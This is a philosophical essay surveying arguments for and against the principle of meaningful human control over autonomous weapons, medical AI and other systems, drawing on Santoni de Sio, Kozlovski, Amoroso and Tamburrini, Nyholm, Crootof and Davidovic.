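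Veluwenkamp thinks tracking has to concern normative reasons because the theory behind it, by Fischer and Ravizza, does. They say that an addict who can't stop taking a drug lacks control, even though she responds to her own desires. This makes sense only if control means responding to the good reasons she has to stop. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this reading to AI systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. On this view, a system that responds only to what motivates its user is not under meaningful control.

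This is probably the better reading, but it changes some of the 2018 verdicts. The commander's weapon does not respond to the strongest reasons against the unlawful attack, so it would now fail the tracking condition. The fixed-rate pump would fail for the same reason when used by an anaesthetist who does not care about her patient.

Atay Kozlovski, in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different problem. If a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund, all the good reasons are against going, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. A defender of Veluwenkamp can answer that respect for people's own choices is itself a normative reason, and that it usually outweighs the others when someone tells a car where to go.

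Veluwenkamp's main objection comes next. Some moral theories hold that moral reasons are the same for everyone. According to classical utilitarianism, the only moral reason to visit one's mother is the happiness that the visit would produce, and this would be an equally good reason for anyone else who could produce as much by visiting her. Philosophers call such reasons agent-neutral. An agent-relative reason is tied to a particular person, like the reason to visit her because she is *my* mother. The objection has three premises:

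1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition does an important part of that work.
3. If all moral reasons are agent-neutral, tracking cannot do it.

The conclusion is that the account, as its supporters first defended it, is incompatible with any theory on which all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The adaptive pump shows why the third premise is plausible. It lowers the dose when breathing slows because the patient might otherwise die. On a utilitarian view, that is a reason for the nurse, the engineer and the hospital's director alike, so we can't tell which of them is in control from the fact that the pump tracks it.

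A principle for all of AI shouldn't depend on utilitarianism being false, so the account needs a reply, and Veluwenkamp considers three. Supporters could insist that some moral reasons are agent-relative, as many people believe, but then every utilitarian would reject the account. They could go back to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone in particular, but then Fischer and Ravizza's theory would no longer support the account. Or they could drop the second premise and use tracing alone to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp prefers the last.

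Accepting this reply would change the original account very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven left open whose reasons a system should track, but their tracing condition explicitly requires a person. It was mainly later writers who used tracking to assign responsibility, for example by arguing that drivers are fully responsible for a car to the extent that it responds to their intentions. The example of the fixed-rate pump also fits the reply, since tracing alone is enough to blame the anaesthetist.

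But supporters then have to explain why tracking belongs in an argument from responsibility. They can say that a system which ignores moral reasons is under nobody's control, even if someone has agreed to answer for it. They can also point out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want people to be responsible in the sense of being able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as open to blame afterwards. Preventing harm is much harder with a machine that does not respond when the moral reasons change. This defence works, but it relies more on safety than the original argument seemed to.

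### When reasons do not settle the choice

A system could track all the right reasons and still have no single best action to take. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that supporters of the account have overlooked how common it is. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal, as though the person should toss a coin. More information or computing power would not help, because there is no hidden fact about which is better.

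It causes trouble for tracking because tracking, as Kozlovski understands it, requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on the balance. Tracking only normative reasons does not help, since good reasons often leave a choice open. A moral operational design domain rules some reasons out but can leave an open choice among the rest.

Kozlovski spends longest on a proposal by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who order reasons by their distance from the action. A driver's wish to take the wheel is close to the action, or "proximal", and her general aim of getting home safely is further away, or "distal". Under their sample rule, a car follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, the car gives an imaginary driver, Lucy, the wheel when she asks for it, but takes it back when she fails to slow down for an obstruction.

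Kozlovski objects that a scale like this needs a common unit for comparing reasons, and that often there isn't one. To show how absurd the idea can become, Kozlovski imagines software that calculates the ideal response to a mutiny by assigning a number to each consideration, from the state of the military unit to the value of deterrence. The criticism seems slightly too strong, because reasons can be ordered by their distance from an action without measuring how much they matter. Lucy's car can prioritize safety without calculating how many minutes at the wheel it is worth. But the rule can't resolve conflicts between equally distant reasons, as mercy and deterrence might be, so a narrower version of the objection still holds.

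Underdetermination also affects tracing. Suppose a program recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another, and the reasons do not settle which patient should get it. The doctor, who has to explain the choice, can say that the chosen patient is younger, but other facts favoured the other patient, and the program cannot show that age outweighs them. Kozlovski allows that her explanation may be enough for *accountability*, the kind of responsibility that concerns blame, which mainly requires showing that the decision did not rest on bad reasons. It is not enough for *answerability*, which requires her to justify the choice, or for *attributability*, which requires the decision to reflect her own values.

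Kozlovski mentions several possible solutions and leaves their development to later research. Designers could resolve the vagueness by picking one precise meaning for a term such as "best candidate", although the choice would be arbitrary. They could make the program withhold a recommendation in such cases, but it would be of little use if the cases were common. Or someone could commit to one of the options. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that when two options are roughly comparable but neither is better, a person who commits to one can thereby give herself a new reason to choose it.

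This does less damage to the account than it first seems, at least for tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons, but they do not say that the reasons must always favour one option. A program that would never give the organ to a patient whose body was certain to reject it, and that would change its recommendation if either patient's condition changed enough to matter, responds to reasons wherever they favour one option. The remaining difficulty is who makes the choice when they don't. A surgeon without any software would be no better able to prove that one of the two patients had the stronger claim, but she could make the choice her own and stand by it. If a designer has settled such cases in advance with a hidden rule, the doctor who passes on the result has made no such choice.

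Kozlovski's objection therefore gives supporters of the principle a new argument. If commitments have to come from people, people should make the choices that reasons do not settle, however accurate the machine is. They can make these choices in advance. For example, a dying patient may have to choose between less pain and a clearer mind, and neither may be better. She can decide with her doctor in the afternoon, and her painkiller pump can follow their decision through the night.

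## The cases from safety, dignity and clinical judgement

Safety and dignity are also reasons to want people in control. A person might catch a machine's mistakes, and some people think it is wrong for a machine to decide who dies even if it makes no mistakes. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) combines these reasons with the argument from responsibility. Amoroso is a lawyer, and Tamburrini is a philosopher who also worked on the paper about surgical robots and emergencies.

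### Three roles for the person in control

Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human controller three roles:

- As a *fail-safe actor*, she prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive damage around its target.
- As an *accountability attractor*, she makes it possible for a court to hold someone criminally responsible if the weapon breaks international law.
- As a *moral agency enactor*, she ensures that a person and not an artefact takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers.

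Control over a weapon is meaningful only if it fulfils all three roles every time. The accountability role mostly repeats the argument from responsibility, but it also gives a reason to reject a common proposal, that the state could simply pay for whatever its autonomous weapons destroy. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation serves to repair damage and a criminal trial to declare that someone did wrong, so neither can replace the other.

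The fail-safe role comes from the laws of war, under which attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin suggested that machines might one day follow these rules better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and engineers can program them to fire more cautiously. Heller (2023) thinks this is only a matter of time. He argues that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier, while real soldiers are biased, emotional and tired, especially in combat.

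Amoroso and Tamburrini answer, without assuming an ideal soldier, that machines make different mistakes from people. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A frightened soldier may make more mistakes overall, but probably not those. So a weapon with a better average record than a soldier could still do something disastrous that a person would easily have prevented.

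The safety case for human control holds only if the supervisor prevents more harm than she causes. This is plausible for most weapons, because a veto can only stop an attack. A mistaken veto leaves an enemy target in place for now, which may lead to harm, but a mistaken attack can't be undone. Missile defense and medicine are different, because a mistaken veto can let a missile through, and withholding a drug can kill a patient just as giving it can.

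The safety argument could also stop applying, since better engineering might eventually remove the strange errors. Amoroso and Tamburrini limit it to the foreseeable future of the technology. They also mention another benefit that does not depend on accuracy. Requiring people to approve attacks keeps a war from moving much faster than they can think, which makes it less likely that opposing autonomous weapons will trigger each other before anyone can stop them.

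### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single form of human control suits every weapon. The Dutch government held that a commander's control at the planning stage is enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this may work for a target that planners have already located, but not for targets that turn up during the mission. The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar to destroy, and in that time the enemy might drive a mobile radar up to a school. A ban on all autonomy, however, would cover Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and which hardly anyone objects to. Putting a person on the loop for every weapon is no solution either, because weapons may become too fast for her to supervise, and automation bias gets worse when her only job is to override decisions a machine has already made.

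They propose "bridge rules" of the form "if the weapon and its use are like this, then people must have at least this much control". The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, it matters whether the weapon attacks or defends, whether civilians are nearby, and whether it learns from data. The "then" part picks one of five levels, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

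1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after the planning or activation stage.

People are in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and off the loop at level 5. The default is level 1 or 2, and states would have to agree on any exception. Level 4 might be acceptable for purely defensive systems that target only objects, such as Iron Dome. Level 3 might be enough for a weapon that targets people in a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians, because the person who approves the attack can still check whether the target is wounded or has surrendered. Weapons that learn,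 loiter or operate in a swarm are harder to predict, which is a reason to keep them at level 1 or 2.

Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the area and time are so limited that the choice of target still reliably traces back to a person. Someone who fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Britain's Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches an area the operator has marked out and hits what it finds there. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not exempt it, and note that the Royal Air Force had a similar worry. An earlier Brimstone had only this mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force urgently requested a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

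One political doubt about the model is that a strict default with exceptions by consensus gives every state a veto over every exception, and powerful states may prefer to have no treaty. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that states with missile shields resist the principle because it seems to threaten those systems, and that the possibility of exceptions might persuade some of them to accept it. They also admit that it would be difficult to specify the right level of human control for every weapon and use. The strict default would, however, apply until states agreed on those levels.

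### The argument from dignity

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) explains that the Red Cross distinguishes objections based on the limits of technology from ethical objections that would apply however good the technology became. The dignity objection is meant as an ethical one. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, wanted campaigners to centre their message on it rather than on the risk to civilians. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) collects several versions, including Human Rights Watch's view that letting "killer robots" make life-or-death decisions conflicts with human dignity.

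Christof Heyns, who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, separated two questions about autonomous weapons: "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) calls human compliance with the laws of war "appallingly low" and concedes on the first question that machines need only do as well as people in the same situation. On the second, he would still forbid machines to kill people without meaningful human control, even if they were better at targeting and could save many lives.

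Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, tries to explain why. She supports the view that giving a machine authority over life and death is *malum in se*, or wrong in itself, however advanced the machine is. Her explanation relies on Stephen Darwall, a philosopher who holds that moral obligations arise between people who can make demands of each other and answer them. She adds Robert Brandom's idea that a responsible agent must be able to give reasons and ask for them. A machine can print a justification, but in Battaglia's view it does not commit itself to what it prints, and it cannot recognise anyone as having the right to challenge it. The argument then has two premises:

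1. Only someone who can recognise a person as a moral equal, and answer for the decision, may decide to kill that person.
2. No machine can do this, however advanced it is.

It follows that nobody should let a machine decide whether to kill a person. The argument doesn't depend on outcomes, because the first premise concerns who decides, not how well. The second premise is a claim about machines that future machines could prove false. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, instead bases the objection on the machine's lack of consciousness, so it might not apply to a conscious machine.

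One objection to the first premise is that people killed in war rarely get reasons from anyone. A soldier under artillery fire can't ask the gunner to justify herself. Defenders can answer that others can ask on his behalf, for example in court, and that the gunner would have to reply. But a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can also be made to explain the launch. She can't explain why it killed this man and not the one beside him, and neither can someone who lays a landmine. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in offending dignity and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, adds that opponents have struggled to agree on an objectionable property shared by all of these weapons and no others.

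The best reply is to accept the comparison. Landmines may be wrong partly for this reason. An artillery barrage is different if a person has decided that everyone in the area is a legitimate target, and an autonomous weapon might be acceptable on the same grounds if it were limited to a small enough area and a short enough time. This is close to the one exception Amoroso and Tamburrini allow at level 5. Defenders of dignity who reply this way must give up the claim that every weapon that picks its own target is wrong in itself, but they can still object strongly to weapons that roam widely or for a long time.

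Kahn also challenges the premise, arguing that an autonomous weapon shows basic respect for dignity if and only if it acts as a responsible combatant would. The philosopher Susanne Burri similarly compares such a weapon to a lion, which shows no disrespect to its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini object that Burri treats the decision to kill as only a check on whether the target is legitimate. A soldier who may lawfully shoot a sleeping enemy can still decide to spare him because his life has value. They quote Robert Sparrow's view that when an autonomous weapon attacks, "there is no one who decides" whether the target lives.

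Burri's lion is a particular problem for Battaglia, who describes machines as causal devices without moral accountability. A causal device cannot insult anyone, so any disrespect must come from the people who deployed the weapon and left the decision to something that cannot consider what a life is worth. This seems right, and more plausible than calling the machine itself disrespectful. Kahn could reply that engineers might program the weapon to spare people whenever a merciful soldier would. Anyone who still objects to that weapon must accept the first premise without further argument.

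The most serious doubt is that keeping people in control could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose that weapons under human control would kill fifty civilians in a campaign and autonomous ones would kill ten. No civilian knows in advance who will be hit, so each of them has a reason to prefer the autonomous weapons. An absolute ban on torture is easier to defend, because it stops people from sacrificing one person for the sake of others. A ban on the more accurate weapon would lead to the deaths of people who never asked for the respect it is meant to show them.

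Defenders can reply that these are seldom the only options. At level 2 or 3, a program can do most of the searching and checking while a person makes the decision, which might preserve most of the gain in accuracy. The conflict remains when there is no time for human approval. Many of those cases involve shooting down missiles, which requires no decision to kill anyone, but some do require one, such as a sudden attack by crewed fast boats. If acting without human approval would lead to far fewer deaths in such a case, it is hard to accept that dignity must take priority. The first premise is more convincing as a weighty reason than as an absolute rule.

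It also seems stronger where the person affected can ask for a reason and get one, as happens every day in clinics but almost never on a battlefield.

### What clinical judgement adds

Omeljančiuk and colleagues make a medical argument that also appeals to dignity. Their view that medicine exists for the good of the ill person comes from Edmund Pellegrino, a physician and philosopher. He derived an "internal morality" of medicine from this purpose and from the meeting between patient and clinician. Illness makes people dependent, and the clinician publicly commits to using her skills for their benefit.

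Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software increasingly helps with the first two. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that the third takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*. For example, two patients may have the same cancer and the same predicted benefit from chemotherapy, but the right treatment may differ if one wants the best chance of living five more years and the other wants to feel well at her daughter's wedding next month.

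They conclude that clinicians have three responsibilities that AI cannot bear. Clinicians have *epistemic* responsibility for how they apply knowledge to a particular person, since an accurate prediction does not justify a treatment. *Relational* responsibility is to respond to the patient as someone suffering. They take this idea from Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the face of a suffering person makes a demand that one cannot refuse. *Phronetic* responsibility is to judge what is right in the individual case, including when to set aside the usual protocol.

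Relational responsibility is a clearer reason for a person to be present than for that person to have control. A nurse can hold a patient's hand while a program sets the dose. The best reply is that patients also trust a clinician because she can change what happens to them. If she can only pass on a program's decision, she can comfort the patient but can't promise to act on what he tells her.

Omeljančiuk and colleagues also dispute the argument that, because clinicians are biased and tired, little is lost if they defer to an accurate system. They reply that with AI these weaknesses turn into over-reliance on it. They cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that "false confirmation", in which a clinician uncritically accepts an AI's agreement with her mistaken first assessment, occurs in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system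 are. Even software that explained its reasoning did not help much. This is a good argument against careless use of AI, but also evidence that a human check can be worth little. The group therefore want hospitals to protect the conditions in which a clinician can think, and set out five requirements.

| Requirement | What it involves | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | Clinicians can set aside a recommendation that conflicts with the patient's values, the context or their own assessment | The decision |
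| No forced automation | Rejecting an output is as easy as accepting it | Room to deliberate |
| Traceability and explainability | Clinicians understand enough about an output to see where it may not fit the patient | Access to knowledge |
| Transparency towards patients | Patients know that AI is in use, what it is for, and its benefits, risks and limits | The patient's part in the decision |
| Clinical authority over tools | Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use in each case | The choice of tools |

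The requirement against forced automation goes further than the AI Act's rule on automation bias because, as the group point out, knowing about the bias doesn't protect people from it. If a program moves on to the next scan when a radiologist agrees with it but makes her write a justification when she disagrees, she will tend to agree however well she understands the bias.

### If AI became more reliable than clinicians

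Even if programs became better than clinicians at diagnosing illness and predicting the effects of treatment, the requirement of transparency towards patients would not change, because it rests on the patient's right to take part and not on anyone's accuracy.

Clinical judgement would keep only part of its primacy. A radiologist who overrules a more reliable program about whether a shadow is a tumour will usually make things worse, unless she has information that it lacks. But a patient's choice not to have the tumour removed is not an error that a better program could correct. Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that a tool's greater accuracy creates a duty to use it but not to defer to it, and their view is most convincing for choices of this kind. The ban on forced automation would narrow in the same way. A hospital might reasonably ask for a written justification when a clinician rejects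 a program's diagnosis, but not when she rejects a treatment that the patient doesn't want.

Traceability would matter less for catching mistakes, but clinicians would still need it to explain a recommendation to the patient and to check that the program was trained on data from similar patients. A program can be more reliable on average but worse for some groups.

Authority over tools would fare worst. The group already accept that a clinician who unjustifiably ignores a tool proven to reduce errors fails in her professional duty. They also say that patients should not be able to use their right of consent to limit a clinician's choice of tools, which seems to protect the profession more than the patient. They reply that they are defending a clinician's choice among the tools available in a particular case, which she needs to carry out her duties, not the profession's power over hospital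 budgets.

So the case for the requirements is strongest where they protect the patient's values and weakest where they protect the clinician's skill. Even the stronger case is open to doubt, because patients could tell a program what they value without a clinician. But many ill people are frightened, confused or unconscious, and others may find out what they want only by talking it over with somebody. A program might eventually hold such conversations well. Omeljančiuk and colleagues are not quite consistent about this prospect, since they write that more data and better designs cannot give AI moral sensitivity, but also that AI systems are "not yet" ethical agents. A lasting principle needs the claim that AI cannot gain moral sensitivity, which is much harder to establish than the claim that it has not done so yet.

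### Whether control is good in itself

If people want control only because it makes machines safer, they should give it up wherever it makes machines more dangerous. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, uses an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order might stop suddenly in the middle of a motorway because a passenger told it to. The passenger has more control than in an ordinary self-driving car, but everyone on the road is less safe.

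Nyholm thinks that some control is also good in itself. Many philosophers have valued self-control this way, including the Stoics, who saw it as part of virtue, and Kant, who saw it as part of a person's inner worth. If AI extends its users' agency, as a notebook might extend someone's memory, then controlling it is a form of self-control. Nyholm applies this to groups too, so a hospital that keeps its software under control shows a kind of virtue. Someone who loses control of an AI system is a little like a drunk driver who loses control of the car.

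One might object that self-control is not always good, since a calm burglar is more dangerous than a nervous one. Nyholm can answer that he calls control over AI good only *prima facie*, so other considerations can outweigh it, and he notes that Kant thought self-control unconditionally good only together with a good will. But then the value of control in itself may be too small to decide many cases where lives are at stake. A person can also exercise self-control in advance, for example by giving her car keys to a friend before a party so that she can't change her mind later.

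Nyholm himself recommends asking who is controlling whom or what, which is a more awkward question for medicine. A hospital's control over a ventilator program is partly control over a patient's breathing. If self-control is what matters, the patient has the best claim to control, and the clinician's control is valuable mainly when she uses it on the patient's behalf. Nyholm's argument fits best where the user and the person affected are the same, as when a diabetic sets the limits on her own insulin pump.

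Controlling other people, by contrast, is usually bad in itself, and this makes humanlike machines troubling. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks that a lifelike one can symbolise a person. Erica, a robot built by Hiroshi Ishiguro, looks like a woman. Wanting complete control over Erica does not wrong the robot, but it resembles wanting complete control over a woman, which would be wrong. Yet leaving such a machine uncontrolled might be unsafe. Nyholm calls this a control dilemma.

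His main solution is to avoid giving robots a human form without a strong reason. There may be such a reason for Kaspar, a robot that therapists use in experimental treatment for autistic children. A missile or a surgical robot does not need a face, so the dilemma hardly affects the principle of meaningful human control where it matters most.

Human control would be harder to justify if a machine became a person. But people already control some of each other's decisions without wronging anyone. A senior surgeon can stop a trainee during an operation because the decision is about the patient, not the trainee's own life. People could supervise an artificial colleague on the same terms. However, a trainee eventually qualifies to work unsupervised, and the principle of meaningful human control currently makes no provision for a machine to do the same.

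## The objection that the principle is too vague

The arguments from responsibility, safety and dignity all assume that people can tell whether a system is under meaningful human control. Critics doubt this. Their objection has two premises:

1. A norm can guide people only if those who accept it can usually tell what it requires.
2. People who accept the principle of meaningful human control often cannot tell what it requires.

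It follows that the principle often gives no guidance, even to its supporters.

The first premise does not require precision. "Drive with due care" sets no exact limit, so drivers can argue about how slowly to go in the rain, but it clearly rules out driving blindfolded. The principle of meaningful human control is also clear at the extremes, though not in the cases between them. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, accepts that a trained and well-informed person who approves everything a weapon does is in control of it, and that the button-presser in Article 36's example is not.

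Crootof, a legal scholar, imagines three states that all accept the principle. State X thinks a person must approve each action. State Y thinks it is enough if a person watches and can veto. State Z thinks the original programming already provides enough control. Suppose all three buy the same naval gun, which shoots down incoming missiles unless an officer cancels. Each can sincerely claim to comply with the principle while treating the gun differently. State X has to leave it switched off or rebuild it to wait for approval, State Y can use it while an officer watches the screen, and State Z can use it with no officer watching.

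X, Y and Z disagree about what counts as control, which is a worse problem than the uncertainty about due care. That uncertainty is ordinary vagueness, as when drivers in the rain disagree about how much care is enough. The disagreement about control is closer to ambiguity. More detail can reduce vagueness, but resolving an ambiguity requires choosing a meaning.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word "meaningful" too vague to be of practical use. According to the article, some people take meaningful control to mean a hand directly on the trigger, while others think an engineer exercises some of it by coding part of a weapon's targeting, even if the weapon then makes its own decisions in battle.

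### What each word leaves open

It helps to take the phrase apart word by word, as at least one philosopher has done.

The word *meaningful* normally implies that some control is worthless. Suppose a program flags a traveller as a security risk. A border officer has all afternoon to review the case and full authority to let him through, but she cannot tell whether the program is right, because it found its pattern in millions of records. Her employer says that her control is meaningful because she can overrule the program. The traveller's lawyer says that she is only guessing. The lawyer seems right, since control requires information as well as time and authority, but it is unclear how much information would be enough. The Delft account has the same gap. Kozlovski points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the account requires someone to understand what a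 system can do, but does not specify whether they must know how the system typically behaves or have expert knowledge of its inner logic. The account is deliberately vague here so that designers can adapt it to different settings.

The principle of meaningful human control doesn't specify which human should have control. For example, a diabetic's insulin pump might adjust its own doses within limits set by her clinic. If she wants wider limits before a marathon and the clinic refuses, a human controls the pump whoever gets their way, so the principle doesn't settle their disagreement. Health researchers tend to think of the clinic first, and the passages that Hille and colleagues reviewed named clinicians far more often than patients as the people in control. The pump's designer and the government also have some control over it, and either could overrule both the patient and the clinic.

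The word *control* leaves open what is being controlled. Suppose a hospital buys a program for detecting skin cancer that its makers trained almost entirely on pictures of pale skin. A dermatologist can reject any result, so the hospital says that she controls the program. A patient with dark skin could reply that control over the training pictures was what mattered, and nobody at the hospital had it. Crootof describes a similar problem in war. One commander sets the rules of engagement, another orders a particular attack and a soldier carries it out. Each controls something different, and states have not agreed at which of these levels humans must exercise control.

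A supporter could answer that all these people should have control over all these things. That may be a good aim for designers, but it is a poor test, because almost every system would fail it somewhere and we still would not know which failures make a system unacceptable. The answer also does not help with the pump, where more control for the patient means less for the clinic.

### Control for what purpose

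Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people should first settle why they want human control. Most discussions skip this question and address who should exercise control and when. She lists five purposes. Control might make a system safer and more accurate, make someone responsible for what it does, or protect the dignity of the people it affects. It might also let those people understand, challenge or consent to decisions about them, as when a prisoner disputes a program's estimate that he will reoffend. Finally, it might help an institution keep the public's trust.

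For the last purpose, the appearance of control may be enough. A person behind the wheel of a self-driving car might reassure pedestrians without making the car any safer. Davidovic claims only that people who want to reassure pedestrians need a different arrangement from people who want fewer crashes. She does not claim that reassurance is a good reason to put someone behind the wheel.

The three most common purposes can also require different arrangements for the same system. An example would be a program that decides at night which of several patients gets the only free intensive care bed.

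If the purpose is safety, the hospital should put people wherever they save the most lives, and Davidovic thinks only evidence can show where that is. If trials show that doctors improve the program's choices, a doctor should approve each one. If tired doctors make the choices worse, people should leave individual decisions to the program. They should still monitor its errors and decide which patients it may assess, and for this they mainly need to know when not to trust the program.

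If the purpose of human control is responsibility, someone has to answer for the choices, but that person could be the head of intensive care, at home. Davidovic thinks she would probably need enough explanation to form a justified belief about the program, but also says that an arbitrary assignment of control might do, as long as it is clear. Kozlovski disagrees, at least about the Delft account, because nobody can meet its tracing condition just by being named responsible. Purely legal responsibility might require even less, since the law could hold the hospital liable as the program's owner.

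If the purpose of human control is to protect dignity, a person should make tonight's decision about these patients. A low error rate is not enough, and neither is a department head who is asleep at the time. Davidovic writes that most accounts of dignity in war require a human to be the final link before a death. She thinks similar reasons could apply to distributing medical resources, even when safety is not at stake.

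A good doctor on the night shift, given enough time, could serve all three purposes. But the purposes conflict if she makes the program's choices worse. Someone who wants control for safety would then take her out of the decision, someone who wants it for dignity would keep her, and both could say they were following the principle. A more detailed definition of control would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about what control is for. Davidovic's argument is therefore more damaging to the principle than the ambiguity of the words "meaningful human control".

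Her argument also suggests a remedy, which is to name the purpose of the control. Defining meaningful human control as the control that makes people answerable already does this. The hospital can then ask whether the head of intensive care knows enough about the program to answer for its choices, which is a fairly definite question. But the principle may lose some support once a purpose is named, because people who wanted control for safety or dignity may find they had agreed to something else. Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid the choice by requiring control over weapons to serve all three purposes, in a form that varies with the weapon. That requirement is harder for the hospital to meet, because it has to give the bed to somebody even if no arrangement serves all three, whereas an army can leave the weapon in storage.

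### The two gaps in health research

The *theoretical gap* is that nobody has worked out the concept for health, although writers often treat it as finished. Many texts connect it with ethical principles, but Hille and colleagues think the connection stays vague without a framework relating those principles to the particular setting, the values of the people in it and the law. They believe the concept may be more developed for weapons than for health, partly because medicine seems to raise a wider range of moral questions about when control is meaningful.

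Even the link between control and responsibility is described in two ways in the texts they reviewed. The usual view is that a surgeon is responsible for what a robot does only if she had control over it. Another is that she is responsible for making sure she has control. Suppose she leaves the robot to work alone and it injures the patient. Her lack of control might excuse her under the first view alone, but under the second, failing to keep control is what she did wrong. The two views are compatible, and most people would probably accept both, but a hospital that writes only the first into its rules gives its surgeons a reason not to supervise the robot.

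Hille and colleagues point out, however, that medicine already has decision procedures, liability rules and an ethical framework, and that these set minimum requirements for control that patients, relatives and clinicians can claim as rights. A patient who can refuse an operation by a human surgeon can presumably refuse one by a robot, even if "meaningful" is left undefined. The existing rules fill part of the theoretical gap, although they will not always fit new machines.

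The *labelling gap* would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition. It arises when people take the label "under meaningful human control" as proof that using a system is justified. Sometimes the label is false, but Hille and colleagues also worry about cases where it is true. For example, a hospital might use a program that recommends which patients can go home early after surgery. A doctor understands the program, has time to check each recommendation, can overrule it and answers for the result. But many of the patients live alone, an hour from the nearest emergency department. The doctor has meaningful human control, but the hospital should still not send these patients home early.

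Supporters such as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues already accept that control is not sufficient, so this is a reason to use the principle carefully rather than reject it. Vagueness makes the mistake easier, because a company can claim meaningful human control when there is no test for it. But a precise test could make the mistake worse, since a hospital is more likely to stop asking questions if a system has an official certificate.

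### Whether ambiguity helps states to agree

Some supporters think the principle's vagueness is useful. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) credit the phrase with "constructive ambiguity", diplomats' term for wording that opposing sides can both accept because each can read it in its own way. This ambiguity may help bridge the gap between states' positions.

Crootof defends the principle more fully. International law depends on the agreement of states, and they often find it easier to agree first on a broad statement, such as that everyone has a right to life, and argue later about abortion or the death penalty. The law on weapons already has two such rules, which forbid weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Both rule out the extremes and leave room for honest disagreement about the rest, which is useful when nobody knows what engineers will invent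 next. Crootof hopes that a rule against weapons that people cannot meaningfully control would work the same way, with states making its meaning more concrete as they applied it.

Her own example shows the limits of this hope. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already illegal because they were indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not indiscriminate. The broad rule could not settle the argument, and campaigners got their ban from a separate treaty that named the mines. The United States did not join it.

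The talks on autonomous weapons have run into a similar difficulty. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the draft under discussion in early 2026 used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control". Article 36 had pointed out years before that "appropriate" is vague in the same way as "meaningful". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text adopted in September affirms the need for human control and judgement, but that states removed its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but if its account is right, states agreed on the need for control partly by deleting words that would have specified for engineers what control involves.

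They also deleted a reference to ethical considerations and limited the text to compliance with the laws of war. In Davidovic's terms, this favours protecting civilians over the dignity of the people targeted, although no state had to declare that preference.

It is hard to tell whether ambiguity has helped or hindered the talks. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, so a precise phrase might only have ended the talks sooner. But the Lieber Institute's assessment is that, after more than a decade, the phrase has not produced a clear and enforceable standard. Ambiguity probably makes negotiations easier to begin but harder to finish. Anews reports that after the November conference the Red Cross called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people. The second ban, at least, would not require states to agree on what control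 means.

Crootof would limit the ambiguity by ruling out any reading of "meaningful human control" that weakens existing legal protections for civilians. She applies this limit to a definition from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that requires a commander to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had objected that nobody has had perfect awareness of a distant target since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. Crootof adds that such a strict standard could be dangerous. A commander who used a piloted bomber instead of a precision-guided missile might have more control, but would put the pilot at risk and probably kill more civilians. She would reject any definition that puts control ahead of the safety of soldiers and civilians.

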